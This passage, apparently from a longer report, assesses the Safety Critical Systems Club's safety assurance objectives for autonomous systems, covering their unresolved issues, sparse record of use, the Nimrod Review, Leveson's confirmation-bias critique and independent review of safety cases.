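The 2022 edition lists three unresolved issues and says that there may be others:

- The objectives rely more on theoretical argument than on practical experience.
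- There is little guidance on integrating pieces of software with each other or with hardware.
- In many cases, it is unclear how best to satisfy an objective or how to demonstrate that a developer has done so.

The club also considers reinforcement learning only partly dealt with, because the link between adaptation and learning during use "remains somewhat opaque". It says most of these issues needed more knowledge and experience than was available, and that a few needed more resources.

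The third issue is the most serious for anyone who wants to rely on the objectives. Without agreement on what good evidence looks like, an assessor may be unable to tell a strong submission from a weak one. For example, COM3-3 requires an algorithm's behaviour to be explainable. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at a seminar in April 2024 found no consensus on minimum requirements for explainability. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree on whether the same detector meets COM3-3.

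### Reported uses of the objectives

In 2022 the Safety Critical Systems Club did not yet consider the objectives "proven through use", and it did not name the projects that had applied them. These projects led to the changes to PLT1-2 and PLT1-3 described earlier, and to better explanations of the terms "variant" and "interacting items". The changes suggest that people tried to apply the objectives and found some of them confusing, but they do not show whether any project found a hazard it would otherwise have missed.

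Detailed public accounts of such projects are hard to find. An undated draft leaflet from the Safety Critical Systems Club mentions use on "various systems" without describing them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) lists the objectives in its bibliography, and the University of York recommends them as further reading, but neither is an example of their use. Companies often keep safety cases confidential, so the objectives may be used more than the published record suggests.

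York's methods have a fuller public record, which includes the SMIRK safety case and *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, which covers the sepsis software mentioned earlier. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana et al., 2024) applied SACE to a real robotic system with hypothetical AI. The robot would handle nuclear material in a sealed box so that operators could stay out of high-risk areas. The Safety Critical Systems Club published this paper two years after it released its own third edition.

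These accounts show that engineers can follow York's methods, but not that doing so makes systems safer. So York's advantage is mainly that outsiders can inspect the work.

An experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could plant 20 flaws in the design of a system and ask teams to review it, giving the objectives to half of the teams. Suppose that teams find ten flaws on average without the objectives and 14 with them, and that results vary between teams with a standard deviation of three. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams needed in each group is about

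n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 4² ≈ 9

Eighteen or twenty teams would be expensive, but not impossibly so for an industry that spends billions on autonomous vehicles.

### From met objectives to a safe system

Good evidence for each objective does not by itself show that the system is safe. Troubitsyna and colleagues regard safety as a property of a whole system, which makes a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction. They say engineers still need techniques for inferring a system's safety from its components' performance. Their argument supports the group's use of three levels, but it also means the step from one level to the next remains a matter of judgement.

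The number of judgements matters too. Suppose an assessor accepts that a developer has met all 44 objectives, and that each verdict has a 99% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all the verdicts are right is

0.99⁴⁴ ≈ 0.64

If each verdict has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that every verdict in a complete set is right falls to about 10%. One wrong verdict is not necessarily dangerous, because the objectives overlap and the platform may have other safeguards. But an assessor should expect some verdicts in a complete set to be wrong, and should concentrate on those where a mistake could kill someone.

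### The Nimrod Review

There is so little direct evidence about the objectives that it helps to look at the record of safety cases in general. Supporters claim that writing a safety case exposes hidden assumptions. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, as saying that a documented case makes it easier to review the arguments and question the evidence.

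The loss of the Nimrod aircraft in 2006 shows how this can fail. BAE Systems had drawn up much of the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, reported in October 2009 that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. The aircraft's roughly 30 years of flying had encouraged the complacency described earlier.

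The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot air pipe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified this danger and prevented the loss. He therefore blamed how people had done the work, not the idea of a safety case. He recommended shorter, clearer documents and wanted to call them "risk cases".

A developer could make the same mistake with the SCSC objectives. The 2022 edition allows a developer to argue that superficial coverage of an objective is enough, and a team that already trusts its product will find such arguments easy to accept.

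### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, made a more basic criticism in 2011. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She preferred hazard analysis, in which engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe.

Her objection can be put as a calculation. Let p be the probability that a system is safe before anyone reads its safety case, a the chance that a safe system gets an approved case, and b the chance that an unsafe one does. After approval, the probability that the system is safe is

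ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being safe before its safety case is assessed. If biased developers can produce an acceptable case for 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones, approval raises that probability only to 54%. If critical reviewers approve 90% of safe systems but only 20% of unsafe ones, approval raises it to 82%. A safety case is therefore strong evidence only if an unsafe system would probably not have got one. Words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" in the objectives make an unsafe system more likely to be approved, unless the assessor interprets them strictly.

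### Errors in published safety arguments

Studies of real safety arguments suggest that mistakes are common. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and two colleagues examined three published arguments, two about European air traffic and one about a Swiss nuclear waste repository, and found faulty reasoning in all three. Three documents are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, and a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

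SMIRK is a more recent example, since nobody corrected its mismatched test limit or overstated scenario coverage before publication. However, other people could find these errors only because Borg and colleagues had released the whole case, which supports the claim that a written argument is easier to challenge.

### Independent review and counter-evidence

Defenders of safety cases answer Leveson by proposing independent review and a deliberate search for reasons to doubt the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt that a developer should consider, but they leave methods of reducing it outside the scope of their study.

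Review helps only if the reviewers actually check the case, as QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows. The 2025 trial of AMLAS-RL is more encouraging because the separate verification team found a weakness the developers had missed, though the trial used only one simulated vehicle.

The SCSC objectives include some independent checking, and at the "Very High" grade an independent party tests the algorithm against its requirements. But a detector can pass that test even if a requirement was badly chosen. The objectives don't include a step to look for flaws in the whole safety argument, so a developer who relies on them has to arrange that separately.

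Reviewers also lack a reliable way to express how much doubt remains. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument could give implausible results. In 2025 Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case for a frontier AI model. They found it difficult to arrive at meaningful numbers but said the attempt had helped them improve the case.
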